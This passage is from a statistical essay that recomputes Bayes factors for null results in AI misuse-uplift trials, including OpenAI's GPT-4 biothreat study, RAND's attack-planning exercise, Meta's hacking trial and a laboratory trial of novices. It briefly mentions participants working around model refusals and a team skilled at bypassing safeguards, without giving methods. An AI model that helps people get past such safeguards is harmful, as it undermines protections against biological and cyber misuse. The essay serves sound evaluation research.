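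The prior's shape matters less than its scale. Someone who expects an uplift of around 1 point, and doubts that it exceeds 2, could reasonably use a half-normal with a standard deviation of 1, an even prior from 0 to 2, or a normal centred on 1 with a standard deviation of 0.5. These give Bayes factors of 1.5, 1.9 and 2.0. Dienes runs the same comparison on a memory test and gets 2.75, 2.01 and 1.98 in favour of an effect. He recommends this as a routine check, and advises collecting more data or admitting that the result is ambiguous if equally defensible shapes lead to different conclusions.

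### A curve instead of a number

Reasonable people will differ about the likely size of uplift, so an analyst can report the Bayes factor for every size and let readers look up the one they think likely. The simplest curve compares each possible uplift with H0. For the two null results it looks like this.

| Uplift under H1 | BF01 when d = 0.2 | BF01 when d = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 points | 1.0 | 0.45 |
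| 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.35 |
| 1.0 | 2.1 | 0.29 |
| 1.5 | 7.9 | 0.39 |
| 2.0 | 55 | 1.0 |
| 3.0 | over 17,000 | 43 |

In the trial with a difference of 0.2 points, the curve passes 3 at an uplift of about 1.2 points and 10 at about 1.6. The trial therefore gives moderate evidence against an uplift of 1.2 points or more, strong evidence against 1.6 or more, and almost no evidence about anything below 1 point. It doesn't help someone who considers an uplift of 0.5 points dangerous on this task, but it helps a lot if the concern is only with 2 points or more. In the trial with a 1-point difference, the curve stays below 1 for every uplift up to 2 points, so the null result provides no evidence against any of them.

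An analyst can draw a similar curve over the width of the prior. For the 0.2-point result and a zero-centred normal, BF01 passes 3 at a standard deviation of about 1.9 points and reaches 10 only at about 6.6. A standard deviation of 6.6 implies a 45% chance that the model shifts the average score by more than 5 points in either direction, which few would accept. Pawel and colleagues ran this kind of check on their cancer data and similarly found that they could count many more of the null results as successfully replicated only by assuming unreasonably large standard deviations. The study of addiction trials recalculated each of its 75 Bayes factors with two alternative effect sizes. The inconclusive share moved from 56% to 63%, and the share favouring no effect by at least 3 to 1 moved from 15% to 13%.

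*On Bayes factor functions* (2025) recommends that researchers publish such a curve, called a Bayes factor function, instead of a single Bayes factor. It plots Bayes factors against the standardised effect size that each prior represents. *A Bayes Factor Framework for Unified Parameter Estimation and Hypothesis Testing* (2024) proposes a "support curve", which keeps the prior under H1 fixed and varies the effect assumed under H0, so that readers can see how well the data support each possible effect, not only zero.

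Readers can draw the simple curve themselves if a paper gives the observed difference and its standard error. Dienes notes that if the standard error is missing, dividing the difference by the t statistic recovers it. If a paper reports only "no significant difference", readers have only that label to use, and at the power of a forty-person trial it gives a Bayes factor of about 1.4 in favor of the null.

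## OpenAI's 2024 trial of experts and students

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) provides the figures for the first published case. It tested whether GPT-4 helps people find the information needed to make a biological threat, and when it appeared in January 2024 it was the largest study of its kind that OpenAI knew of. GPT-4 is long out of date, and Fortune (2025) reported that by June 2025 OpenAI expected some successors of its o3 model to reach the high-risk class for biology in its safety framework. The trial therefore gives little information about present risk, but it illustrates the method well because the published verdict does not match the evidence behind it.

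OpenAI recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and professional laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. In each cohort, it randomly assigned 25 people to use only the internet and 25 to use GPT-4 as well. The experts with GPT-4 used a research-only version that answered dangerous questions directly. The students with GPT-4 used the standard version, which sometimes refused, and they spent a fair amount of time trying to get around the refusals. A comparison between the cohorts therefore mixes the effect of expertise with the effect of the model version.

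Each participant worked alone through five research tasks in a supervised session of up to five hours. Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity firm, wrote the tasks and the marking scheme. Graders scored each answer from 1 to 10 for accuracy, completeness and innovation without knowing which arm it came from. The study also recorded the time taken and how hard participants found each task. Accuracy was the main outcome, and an accuracy score of 10 meant that the step would succeed. Anyone who missed an early step got no credit for the more advanced steps that depended on it. Walsh (2024), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, notes that a person with one early mistake could therefore score about as low as a person who had found nothing. This rule makes scores noisier, which weakens the evidence a null result can provide.

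With GPT-4, accuracy was on average 0.88 points higher for experts and 0.25 points higher for students. Completeness was 0.82 points higher for experts and 0.41 points higher for students. OpenAI saw no clear change in innovation, time or difficulty. It ran one-sided t-tests, which look only for improvement, for every outcome, task and cohort, with a Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. After the correction, no difference was significant. The rank-based Mann-Whitney test gave the same result. OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 gives "at most a mild uplift" in accuracy, too small to be conclusive, though it also thought that the research-only model may help experts find information. A footnote adds that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if OpenAI had tested only that outcome, without a correction.

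### Recovering the standard error

Calculating a Bayes factor requires the observed difference and its standard error. OpenAI's text gives the differences, but no standard deviations, confidence intervals or exact p-values for them. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga et al., 2025) proposes a reporting standard for dangerous-capability benchmarks. The standard includes measures of uncertainty and a statement of which results would rule a capability in or out, and either would help here.

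Most papers report enough to calculate the standard error of the difference between arms. If they give each arm's standard deviation, the standard error is √(SD₁²/n₁ + SD₂²/n₂), where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of people in each arm. If they give a 95% confidence interval, its width is about 3.92 standard errors. An exact p-value can be converted into a number of standard errors, and dividing the difference by that number gives the standard error. In the constructed trial of forty people, the interval from −1.0 to 1.4 gives 2.4/3.92, or 0.61. The p-value of 0.75 corresponds to 0.32 standard errors, so the difference of 0.2 gives 0.2/0.32, or 0.63. The true value was 0.63, and the interval gives a slightly lower figure because of rounding.

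Even when a paper reports only whether a difference was significant, readers can use that result to bound the standard error. With 25 people per arm, a one-sided test at the 5% level requires a difference of at least 1.68 standard errors. OpenAI's footnote implies that the experts' 0.88-point difference passed that test, so its standard error is at most 0.88/1.68, or about 0.52 points.

The correction for multiple tests sets a lower limit on the standard deviation of participants' scores. Five outcomes, five tasks and two cohorts make 50 tests, which puts the significance threshold at 0.001 and the required difference at 3.27 standard errors. The 0.88-point difference was smaller than that, so the standard error is at least 0.88/3.27, or 0.27 points. For two groups of 25, the standard error is 0.283 times the standard deviation, which must then lie between about 0.95 and 1.86 points. If OpenAI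 corrected for fewer tests, the lower limit is higher, about 1.3 points for five tests.

The footnote is very unlikely to refer to the students. A 0.25-point difference would be significant only if their scores had a standard deviation of about half a point, which is implausibly small on a 10-point scale. That leaves no useful limits on their standard deviation, so the calculations below try values from 1 to 2.5 points. Exact standard deviations computed from the data OpenAI released with the study could replace the ranges.

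### Turning a developer's threshold into a prior

An effect prior should reflect the size of uplift that would matter, and the developer's own standard is the obvious source for that size. OpenAI did not name a score change that it would treat as meaningful, and it listed the lack of such a threshold among the study's limitations. It did name an accuracy score of 8 out of 10 on a task as a level of concern, but converting that level into an uplift requires a baseline score.

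Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, list the trial's uplift as a ratio of 1.15, meaning that the AI arm performed 15% better than the internet-only arm. If that ratio describes the experts' accuracy, their internet-only average was 0.88/0.15, or about 5.9, which is about 2 points below a score of 8. If it describes both cohorts together, the internet-only average was about 3.8, which is about 4 points below 8. The calculation below uses 2 points, the more cautious choice. Using 4 points would raise a typical BF01 for the experts from 0.24 to 0.45.

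An uplift smaller than the gap to the threshold can also be worth worrying about, because many people start just below the threshold. If the experts' average scores follow a bell curve centred on 5.9 with a standard deviation of 1.4, about 6% of them would average 8 or more without the model. Adding 0.88 points to everyone's score, which is less than half the gap, would raise this to about 19%.

The three priors are half-normal distributions with standard deviations of 0.5 points (modest), 2 points (the threshold prior) and 5 points (wide). The wide prior is included to show the effect of a careless choice, because it puts substantial weight on uplifts that no participant starting near 6 could achieve.

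### The Bayes factors

OpenAI published no Bayes factors. Those below are arithmetic from its published differences, using the formula from the constructed trial. The experts come first.

| SD of experts' scores | Standard error | One-sided p | BF01, modest prior | BF01, threshold prior | BF01, wide prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.28 | 0.002 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| 1.4 | 0.40 | 0.016 | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.55 |
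| 1.8 | 0.51 | 0.045 | 0.38 | 0.52 | 1.2 |

The data favour uplift in eight of the nine cells. In the middle row, which is a reasonable central guess, they favour it by about 5 to 1 under the modest prior and 4 to 1 under the threshold prior. The top row somewhat overstates the evidence because the formula treats the standard deviation as known. The bottom row is weak evidence under every prior, and only an unreasonably wide prior brings BF01 above 1. The expert result, though null, is therefore probably moderate evidence for uplift, and at worst almost no evidence.

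The data are much less favourable to a large uplift. If H1 is an uplift of exactly 2 points, BF01 is 4.6 in the middle row and 2.5 in the bottom row, in favour of no uplift. The observed 0.88 points is slightly nearer to zero than to 2. Neither value fits the data well, and an uplift between them would fit better, so the result is somewhat reassuring for a reader who cares only about whether the average expert reaches 8.

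The students' result is quite different.

| SD of students' scores | BF01, modest prior | BF01, threshold prior | BF01, wide prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 7.4 |
| 1.8 | 1.0 | 2.7 | 6.4 |
| 2.5 | 1.0 | 2.3 | 5.3 |

The Bayes factor here depends mainly on the prior and hardly at all on the unknown standard deviation. A larger standard deviation makes a 0.25-point difference look closer to zero, which favors H0, but it also makes the trial worse at distinguishing the hypotheses, and the two effects roughly cancel. The students' scores are no evidence against a modest uplift and weak evidence against the larger uplifts that the threshold prior allows. This evidence is also limited to a model that sometimes refused to answer, used by students who were more educated and experienced than OpenAI had intended.

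### The dispute over the correction

Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, argued that the study should worry readers more than comfort them, although press reports had treated it as good news. He mainly objected to the Bonferroni correction, which is meant to restrain researchers who make many comparisons without a hypothesis and then report whichever one looks striking. He argued that OpenAI had one obvious question before it collected data, whether a language model makes people more accurate, and that this question needed one test and no correction. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that a single test would have given a significant result. Marcus thought the error was probably inadvertent and called for a larger trial of experts with a single preregistered test.

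Some correction for multiple comparisons is reasonable, because 50 tests of a useless model at the 5% level would produce two or three significant results by chance, and a company that highlighted those would overstate the model's effect. This justifies caution about any single task or outcome, but not applying the same threshold to the overall accuracy score, which the study was designed to measure.

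OpenAI shared some of these doubts. It warned that common statistical methods are designed to avoid false positives, while in a test for dangerous capabilities a false negative may be much worse. But it still applied one of the strictest corrections available and wrote "not statistically significant" in its summary. Vaccaro and colleagues want uplift trials to use lenient corrections and report raw and corrected p-values side by side.

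Some of Marcus's other arguments are weaker. He noted that the experts in the AI arm did better on all five tasks, and compared this to five coins all landing tails, which happens once in 32 tries. But the same 50 people did all five tasks. If chance put slightly better biologists in the AI arm, all five scores would rise together, so the five results are much weaker evidence than five separate coin tosses.

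His most striking example was a single task on which 4 of 25 experts with the model reached 8 out of 10, against 1 of 25 without it. OpenAI had compared such counts with Barnard's exact test, a test for differences between two proportions, and found nothing significant. The counts are also weak evidence when measured with a Bayes factor. Suppose H0 gives both arms one shared success rate, H1 gives the AI arm the higher of two rates, and all rates are equally plausible beforehand. BF01 is then about 1.1, which means that with so few successes, even a fourfold difference is almost equally probable under the two hypotheses.

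Counting successes also discards much of the information in the scores. An expert who improves from 4 to 7 doesn't affect the count, while one who improves from 7 to 8 adds one success. Even so, the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports pass rates for OpenAI's next trial of this type, which had three arms, with help from the internet, from GPT-4o or from a research-only version that didn't refuse.

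### A stricter threshold and the same evidence

The correction changed the conclusion about the experts, although their data stayed the same. The table uses the middle estimate of the experts' standard deviation, 1.4 points, and the modest prior.

| Number of tests counted | p-value threshold | Difference needed | Verdict on 0.88 points | BF01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.66 | significant | 0.18 |
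| 5 | 0.01 | 0.95 | null | 0.18 |
| 50 | 0.001 | 1.29 | null | 0.18 |

The number of tests doesn't enter the Bayes factor because it doesn't change the probability of the observed scores under H0 or H1. An analyst who adds a question about difficulty to the end of a session and tests the answers learns nothing new about accuracy.

Knowing only that a result was "not significant" is weaker evidence of no uplift under the stricter threshold. With these figures, a single uncorrected test has about 80% power to detect a 1-point uplift, so a null result would favour no uplift by 4.75 to 1, as in the textbook case. Correcting for 50 tests cuts power to about 25%, and a null result then favours no uplift by only 1.3 to 1. A stricter correction makes null results more common and each of them less informative, so it is a poor way to show that a model is safe.

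The uncorrected result is still not strong. If the experts' standard deviation was 1.8 points, the one-sided p-value was 0.045, and the data favoured uplift by only 2.6 to 1 under the modest prior. If OpenAI had reported a significant result, readers could have overrated it as easily as others underrated the null result. Walsh, who followed the dispute, correctly observed that the same differences could become significant in a much larger trial, but such a trial could also have found smaller differences.

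### Where the number of outcomes does matter

The number of outcomes a study measured still matters in a Bayesian analysis, but it should be accounted for in the prior odds. If an analyst thinks a model is equally likely to affect none of 50 unrelated outcomes or at least one, each outcome has only about a 1.4% prior probability of a real effect, because 0.986^50 is about one half. The prior odds for any one outcome are then 72 to 1 in favour of no uplift. A BF01 of 0.18 lowers them to 13 to 1, which leaves a 7% probability of uplift. With even prior odds on a single planned question, the same data would give a probability of roughly 85%.

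The right prior odds depend on how the outcomes are related, and the 50 in OpenAI's study are connected. If GPT-4 helps biologists find technical information, it should help on most of the tasks, and a gain in accuracy should bring some gain in completeness. Overall accuracy was also the study's motivating question. The time measurements and difficulty ratings don't make uplift in accuracy less plausible, so there is no reason to start the accuracy question at odds of 72 to 1 against uplift.

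The discount does apply to a result chosen because it was the largest, such as the task with 4 successes against 1. Its Bayes factor was already close to 1, and any allowance for the other four tasks would further lower the probability of uplift on that task. Selection is also a reason to publish every comparison. A reader who sees only the most extreme of 50 Bayes factors can calculate correctly from it and still be misled, because they can't tell how many others there were.

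### How the verdict travelled

Later readers mostly repeated the trial's verdict without its circumstances. In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2025) list the trial as finding "no statistically significant uplift" and conclude that access to information through current language models does not meaningfully increase the risk of an attack. They also argue, independently of the trial, that information is only an early stage in making a weapon and that materials, laboratories and practical skill remain obstacles. But the trial cannot support their claim about access to information, and its expert arms, if anything, point towards uplift.

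*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), a study of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, more carefully describes OpenAI's result as not significant "after correction". Its own trial, with 527 red teams, also used a Bonferroni correction.

Vaccaro and colleagues recommend that researchers who get a non-significant result test for equivalence instead of stopping at "no significant difference". OpenAI's expert data allow a rough version of this test. At every standard deviation in the experts' table, the data would support a claim that average uplift was below 2 points, but not a claim that it was below 1 point. Policymakers would have learned more from a statement like that than from the word "significant", and would have had to ask which of the two figures mattered.

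Developers continue to draw the stronger conclusion. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial of whether novices planned better with a new model, Beam, than with an existing one, Kimi K3. The difference was not significant. The developer attributed this to the small sample and an outlier, but still concluded that neither model offers "material bio uplift" to novices. A small sample and an outlier are reasons to expect a Bayes factor near 1. A comparison between two models also cannot show that both are harmless, since two equally helpful models would produce the same null result.

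## RAND's team study and Meta's hacking trial: what counts as one observation

OpenAI's participants worked alone and each supplied one accuracy score, so the standard error depended on the number of people. In two other trials with null results from 2024, RAND had people work in teams of three and Meta tested each volunteer twice. Counting people gives the wrong standard error for both trials, and therefore the wrong Bayes factor. The models they tested date from 2023 and mid-2024 and are long out of date, so the trials are now useful mainly for their designs.

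### Twelve teams

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes an exercise in which researchers played attackers and wrote a plan for a biological attack. The main comparison involved 12 teams of three people. RAND wrote four scenarios and gave each to three teams. One of the three had only the internet, and the other two also had one of two unnamed language models, A or B. The study therefore compared four internet-only teams with eight teams that had a model. Each team had seven weeks and up to 80 hours of work per member.

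Four biology experts and four security experts scored each plan from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). RAND combined the biological and operational scores into a viability score by taking their geometric mean (the square root of their product), so that good logistics couldn't make up for unworkable biology. RAND published every team's viability score.

| Scenario | Internet only | Model A | Model B |
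|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.21 | 2.87 | 1.98 |
| 2 | 4.32 | 5.11 | 3.24 |
| 3 | 3.57 | 2.37 | 3.24 |
| 4 | 2.99 | 4.22 | 3.37 |
| Average | 3.52 | 3.64 | 2.96 |

The eight teams with a model averaged 3.30, 0.22 points below the internet-only teams (t-test, t = −0.49, p = 0.64). Model A's teams scored 0.12 points above the internet-only teams and model B's scored 0.56 below, but neither difference was significant. No plan came near 7, where the scale's "satisfactory" band begins.

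RAND reported no statistically significant difference in viability. It also made the much stronger claim that planning such an attack is "beyond the capability frontier of LLMs available in summer 2023". Elsewhere Mouton and colleagues are more careful, noting the small sample and writing that their results "do not and could not disprove the existence of risk".

### One plan is one observation

The main comparison involved 36 people, and eight judges produced 96 scores, but the sample size is the number of teams. The three members of a team write one plan and share its score, so an unusually good biologist on the team benefits all three. They therefore don't provide three separate pieces of evidence about how much a model helps attackers.

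Statisticians express this as an effective sample size, the number of independent observations that would carry the same information. For n people in groups of m it is

effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

where ρ is the correlation between the scores of two people in the same group. RAND scored only the joint plan, so ρ is 1 and 36 people amount to 36/3, or 12 observations. If RAND had instead given each member a separate test at the end, and teammates' scores had correlated at 0.5, the 36 people would have been worth 18 observations.

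Extra judges help less than extra teams because they reduce the error in measuring each plan but not the differences between teams. Suppose the true quality of plans has a standard deviation of 0.8 points across teams, and a single judge's error has a standard deviation of about 1 point. With four judges, the variance of a team's score is 0.64 + 0.25. With forty, it is 0.64 + 0.025, which lowers the standard error by about 14%. Keeping four judges and recruiting a third more teams would lower it by the same amount.

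The final scores from RAND's eight judges weren't independent of each other. The judges first scored the plans separately, then met for two days, where those with the lowest and highest scores for each plan explained their reasoning before everyone submitted a final score. This kind of discussion probably makes the scores more accurate, but it also means that eight scores count as fewer than eight independent observations.

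RAND itself correctly counted each team as one observation. A t-test on the 12 scores in the table, with one observation per team and different spreads allowed in each arm, reproduces RAND's t-value of −0.49. The standard error is 0.46 points.

### The Bayes factor for teams and for people

RAND published no Bayes factors. Those below apply the formula from the constructed trial to its published scores. The priors are half-normal with standard deviations of 0.5, 1 and 2 points. RAND set no threshold for meaningful uplift, but it said its sample could have detected a change of about 1 point, which makes the 1-point prior a natural choice. Because there were so few teams, Dienes's small-sample correction raises the standard error from 0.46 to 0.56.

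The other two rows repeat the calculation with the wrong unit of observation. In the second row, each person counts as an observation and is given the team's score. In the third, each judge's score counts as an observation, as if all the judges had agreed exactly.

| What counts as one observation | Observations | Standard error | BF01, SD 0.5 | BF01, SD 1 | BF01, SD 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
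| a team | 12 | 0.56 | 1.6 | 2.7 | 4.9 |
| a person | 36 | 0.25 | 3.9 | 7.5 | 15 |
| a judge's score | 96 | 0.15 | 8.3 | 16 | 33 |

Under the middle prior, the data favour no uplift by 2.7 to 1 if each team counts as one observation. Counting people instead raises the apparent ratio to 7.5 to 1, and counting scores raises it to 16 to 1, which would move the evidence from weak to "moderate" and then "strong". Someone who began with 50% confidence in no uplift would end at 73% counting teams, 88% counting people or 94% counting scores, although RAND would have learned no more about the models by counting people or scores.

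Counting people instead of teams exaggerates the evidence in whichever direction it points. If the teams with a model had scored 0.9 points higher than the others, with the same spread, the Bayes factor would have favoured uplift by 2.4 to 1 with teams as the observations and by about 250 to 1 with people.

RAND's statement about detecting a 1-point change also needs care, because if the true uplift were 1 point, the trial would have found a significant result only about half the time. With a standard error of 0.46, an observed difference has to exceed about 1.03 points to be significant. RAND added that detecting a difference of 0.22 would take a sample ten times larger, but that sample would give a t-value of only about 1.5. Reaching significance would take about 16 times as many teams.

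The comparison also pools two quite different models. Model A refused many detailed questions, while model B answered more readily but slowed its teams down. For model A alone, with four teams against four, the middle prior gives a BF01 of about 1.2. The pooled figure of 2.7 therefore depends heavily on model B's poor results and isn't evidence about each model separately.

### Why the teams differed so much

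Three extra teams, all with access to a model and assigned to scenario 3, show how much the choice of people mattered. Two had operational experience but little knowledge of biology or language models, and they scored 1.25 and 2.12, the lowest and third-lowest of all 15 plans. The third team was skilled at getting round a model's safeguards and scored 5.24, the highest of all. That score is somewhat inflated because only four judges rated the plan and they skipped the discussion, which had lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average. RAND attributed the third team's success to diligent reading of the scientific literature, with little contribution from the model.

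The gap between these teams is about 4 points, compared with an average difference between the arms of 0.22. RAND concluded that team make-up was a greater source of variation than model access. A trial of this kind could therefore gain a lot by matching teams on skill before randomising them, or by testing each team at the start and measuring its improvement.

RAND gave each scenario to one team of every type, so teams can be compared within a scenario. In principle, this removes differences in scenario difficulty from the noise. With these 12 scores, however, the standard error is still 0.46, and estimating the four scenario averages uses up some of the little information available.

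RAND could not have gained observations by randomising individuals within teams, because a member with a model would share its output with teammates who had none, and the comparison would no longer isolate the effect of access. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends randomising at the level where people influence each other, which here is the team. RAND did this, which left a sample of 12 teams. Having the same people plan alone would have produced 36 observations, but attackers who work alone may not represent a group with a strategist and a biologist.

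RAND also read the chat logs and interviewed the teams, but this evidence doesn't enter the Bayes factor. Several teams said they had gone back to ordinary search because the model refused to help or needed constant checking. This suggests that these two models were of little use with their safeguards on. It is weaker evidence about a model without safeguards, which RAND did not test. The scores alone only weakly favour no uplift, so the claim about a capability frontier rests mostly on the logs and interviews.

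### Meta's volunteers, each tested twice

*CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024) gives the detailed account of Meta's hacking trial, which tested Llama 3 405B, the largest model introduced in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). The volunteers were 62 Meta employees, 31 of them experts in offensive security and 31 with a technical background but no such expertise. Each spent an hour on a practice hacking challenge with a search engine, then an hour on a different challenge with the search engine and a version of the model without safeguards. Each challenge had four checkpoints, called phases, and a reviewer checked the volunteers' records against their terminal logs.

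The novices completed 32 phases without the model and 39 with it, an increase of 22%. On phases they reached in both hours, they were an average of 9 minutes and 12 seconds faster with the model. None finished all four phases in either hour. The experts completed 6% fewer phases with the model but were 1 minute and 44 seconds faster on those they reached in both hours. Meta compared the speed and rate of completion with a log-rank test, which compares how quickly two groups reach an event. The p-values were 0.34 for novices and 0.75 for experts.

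Wan and colleagues call the uplift for both groups "negligible" in the main text. They are more cautious in the appendix, where they write that because the results were not significant and the design may have introduced bias, "sound conclusions cannot be drawn" about whether the model, chance or something unmeasured caused the novices' gain.

### What the second test removes

People differ a great deal in hacking skill, and in a trial with separate arms those differences are part of the noise. If each person serves as their own comparison, a volunteer who is very good is very good in both hours, and the difference between the two hours cancels most of that out. Let σ be the standard deviation of people's scores, n the number of people and ρ now the correlation between a person's two scores. The standard error of the average change is

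s = √( 2σ²(1 − ρ) / n )

Suppose scores have a standard deviation of 1 phase and each person's scores in the two hours correlate at 0.5. With 31 people, the within-person design gives a standard error of 0.18 phases. Splitting the same people into two arms would give 0.36, and matching the within-person design would take 124 people. If the correlation were 0.75, a trial with separate arms would need 248 people to match it. Even at zero correlation, the within-person design needs half as many people, because each person supplies two scores.

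Correlation between a person's two hours helps in Meta's trial, because subtracting one hour's result from the other removes whatever the two share. In RAND's study, teammates were in the same arm, so whatever they shared moved that arm's average up or down, and correlation between them reduced the information.

Meta's test did not pair each person's results with and without the model. It compared all the phases attempted with the model against all those attempted without it, as though different people had done them. If everyone took the phases in order, the 31 novices made 63 attempts in the first hour and 70 in the second, or 133 in all. Attempts by one person are no more independent than members of one team. Treating them as independent tends to make a p-value too small, while ignoring the pairing tends to make it too large. Without the individual records, nobody can tell which error was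 bigger.

### Bayes factors over a range of spreads

Meta did not publish how much individual volunteers' scores changed between the two hours, so the calculation has to use a range of values. The 31 novices gained 7 phases in total, or 0.23 each. If scores have a standard deviation of 1 phase, the standard deviation of the changes is about 1.4 when the two hours are uncorrelated, 1.0 at a correlation of 0.5 and 0.7 at 0.75. As a rough check, a p-value of 0.34 corresponds to 0.95 standard errors, which would make the standard error 0.24 phases and the standard deviation of the changes about 1.3. That is near the top of the range, as expected from a test that ignored the pairing.

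Meta gave only the percentage change for the experts. The table assumes that they averaged 2.5 phases without the model, so a 6% drop is 0.15 phases. The priors are half-normal with standard deviations of half a phase and one phase. All the Bayes factors are calculated from Meta's published figures and these assumptions, and they assume that the model caused the whole change.

| SD of individual change | Standard error | Novices, prior 0.5 | Novices, prior 1 | Experts, prior 0.5 | Experts, prior 1 |
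|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.13 | 0.47 | 0.85 | 8.5 | 17 |
| 1.0 | 0.18 | 0.83 | 1.5 | 5.0 | 9.8 |
| 1.4 | 0.25 | 1.0 | 1.7 | 3.3 | 6.2 |

The novices' result is no evidence either way, since its Bayes factor ranges from 2 to 1 in favour of uplift to 1.7 to 1 against it. The experts' result is moderate evidence of no uplift in most cells and strong evidence in one. The assumed average makes little difference, as using 2 or 3 phases changes the 5.0 in the middle row to 4.6 or 5.5. "Negligible" is therefore a fair summary for the experts if nothing else changed between the two hours, but the data don't support it for the novices.

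### What the order adds back

Every volunteer had the model in the second hour, so the trial can't separate the model's effect from any other difference between the first and second hours of hacking. Meta randomised which challenge came first, so a difference in difficulty would not favour either hour on average, but it did not randomise in which hour people had the model.

Several of the possible order effects that Meta lists would make the model look more helpful than it was. The volunteers may have carried techniques over from the first challenge, and they were already warmed up when they started the second one five to ten minutes later. Other effects would make the model look less helpful, such as sessions that overran into people's meetings and one volunteer's decision to wait for the model's complete answers because the observers might want them. After an outage, seven experts had to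 do their second hour on a later day.

Suppose each novice would have completed a quarter of a phase more in a second hour without the model, through practice alone. The model's effect would then be about −0.02 phases. If time pressure would instead have reduced their progress by a quarter of a phase, the model's effect would be 0.48 phases.

A Bayes factor can include the order effect as a second source of error, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of, for example, 0.25 phases. Its variance adds to that of the average change, so in the middle row the standard error rises from 0.18 to 0.31. The experts' BF01 falls from 5.0 to 2.6 under the narrower prior and from 9.8 to 4.8 under the wider one. The novices' values rise from 0.83 to 1.1 and from 1.5 to 1.8, so the data do not favour uplift under either prior.

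More volunteers would not reduce this error, because an order effect biases everyone's second hour in the same way. If individual changes have a standard deviation of 1 phase and the order effect has an uncertainty of 0.25 phases, the effective sample size cannot exceed 1²/0.25², or 16 people, however many take part.

The usual remedy is to give half the volunteers the model in the first hour and the other half in the second, so that practice raises scores with the model for one half and without it for the other. This works less well for AI than for many treatments, because someone who learns a method from the model in the first hour can still use it in the second. Scores without the model then include some of the uplift, so the trial understates it. A third group that does both hours without the model would measure the practice effect directly, but this requires more people.

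The sessions created a smaller problem. Meta ran six sessions for each group, with about five people in each and different supervisors. A slow start that affects both hours cancels out in each person's change between them, but an overrun affects only the hour with the model, and it affects everyone in the session. If people's changes correlated at only 0.1 within a session, the 31 novices would provide about as much information as 22 independent novices.

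Volunteers may also not learn to use a model well in one hour. Meta gave its volunteers no guidance on using the model and didn't tell them which one it was. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees complained that studies tend to confuse how well people use AI now with how well they would use it after several years of practice, and safety decisions often depend on the latter.

Later work used separate arms and newer models. In *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) report a RAND trial for the UK's AI Security Institute in which 157 people, half of them with AI, attempted three chains of hacking tasks. Most estimates of uplift in completing a whole chain were not significant, but on the easiest chain, novices with AI succeeded 18 percentage points more often than those without. If about half the participants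 were novices, the standard error of that difference was at most 11 points, and under a half-normal prior with a standard deviation of 20 points the data would favour uplift by at least 2 to 1. A month later, in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) concluded that AI as of April 2026 makes offensive cyber capabilities much more widely available than the models of 2025 did, even to people without special expertise.

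## The Active Site laboratory trial: four completions against five

The trials by OpenAI, RAND and Meta scored written plans or counted partial progress through a hacking exercise. The largest misuse trial in a physical laboratory had a yes-or-no main outcome, and nearly everyone in both arms failed. Its Bayes factor is based on the nine people who succeeded, and can range from below 2 to 300 million depending on the assumptions. The largest values come from wrongly guessing how often novices succeed without AI.

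### The trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial run by Active Site, a research non-profit formerly called Panoplia Laboratories. Active Site recruited 153 people from the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. Between 26 June and 22 August 2025, participants attended up to 39 four-hour laboratory sessions. They worked alone on tasks that together imitate making a virus from its genetic sequence, using low-risk materials and a virus that cannot replicate by itself. They received the goal of each task but no instructions, and had to pick the right materials from an inventory that also listed irrelevant ones.

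An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 people to the AI arm and 76 to the internet-only arm. The AI arm could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the developers' safety classifiers switched off. These included Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3 at the start, and GPT-5 from 7 August. The internet-only arm could use search engines, videos and textbooks, and could read forums but not post. Firewalls blocked its access to AI tools. Everyone took a four-hour course in using language models before randomisation. Staff assessed the samples without knowing which arm they came from.

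Participants in this trial worked separately, so each person counts as one observation, unlike the members of RAND's teams. Nobody switched between conditions, so the effect of practice can't be mistaken for help from the model, as it could in Meta's trial.

The main outcome was completing all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people in the AI arm (5.2%) and five of the 76 in the internet-only arm (6.6%) completed all three. The risk ratio is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. Hong and colleagues used a one-sided Fisher's exact test, which gives the probability that, with nine completions in total, chance alone would put four or more in the AI arm. The p-value was 0.759.

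With only nine completions in total, the AI arm needed at least eight of them for a significant result in its favour. A split of seven to two would have given a p-value of 0.086.

The 25 people who left early or missed too many sessions counted as failures. Leaving them out changes little, because there are then four completions among 64 people in one arm and five among 64 in the other. Four people in the internet-only arm admitted using AI tools at some point, and excluding them did not change any of the trial's conclusions.

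### What the planners and forecasters expected

Before the trial, the organisers simulated the core tasks and estimated completion rates of 18.8% in the internet-only arm and 40.4% in the AI arm. At those rates, about 75 people per arm would give 90% power, and the trial enrolled that many.

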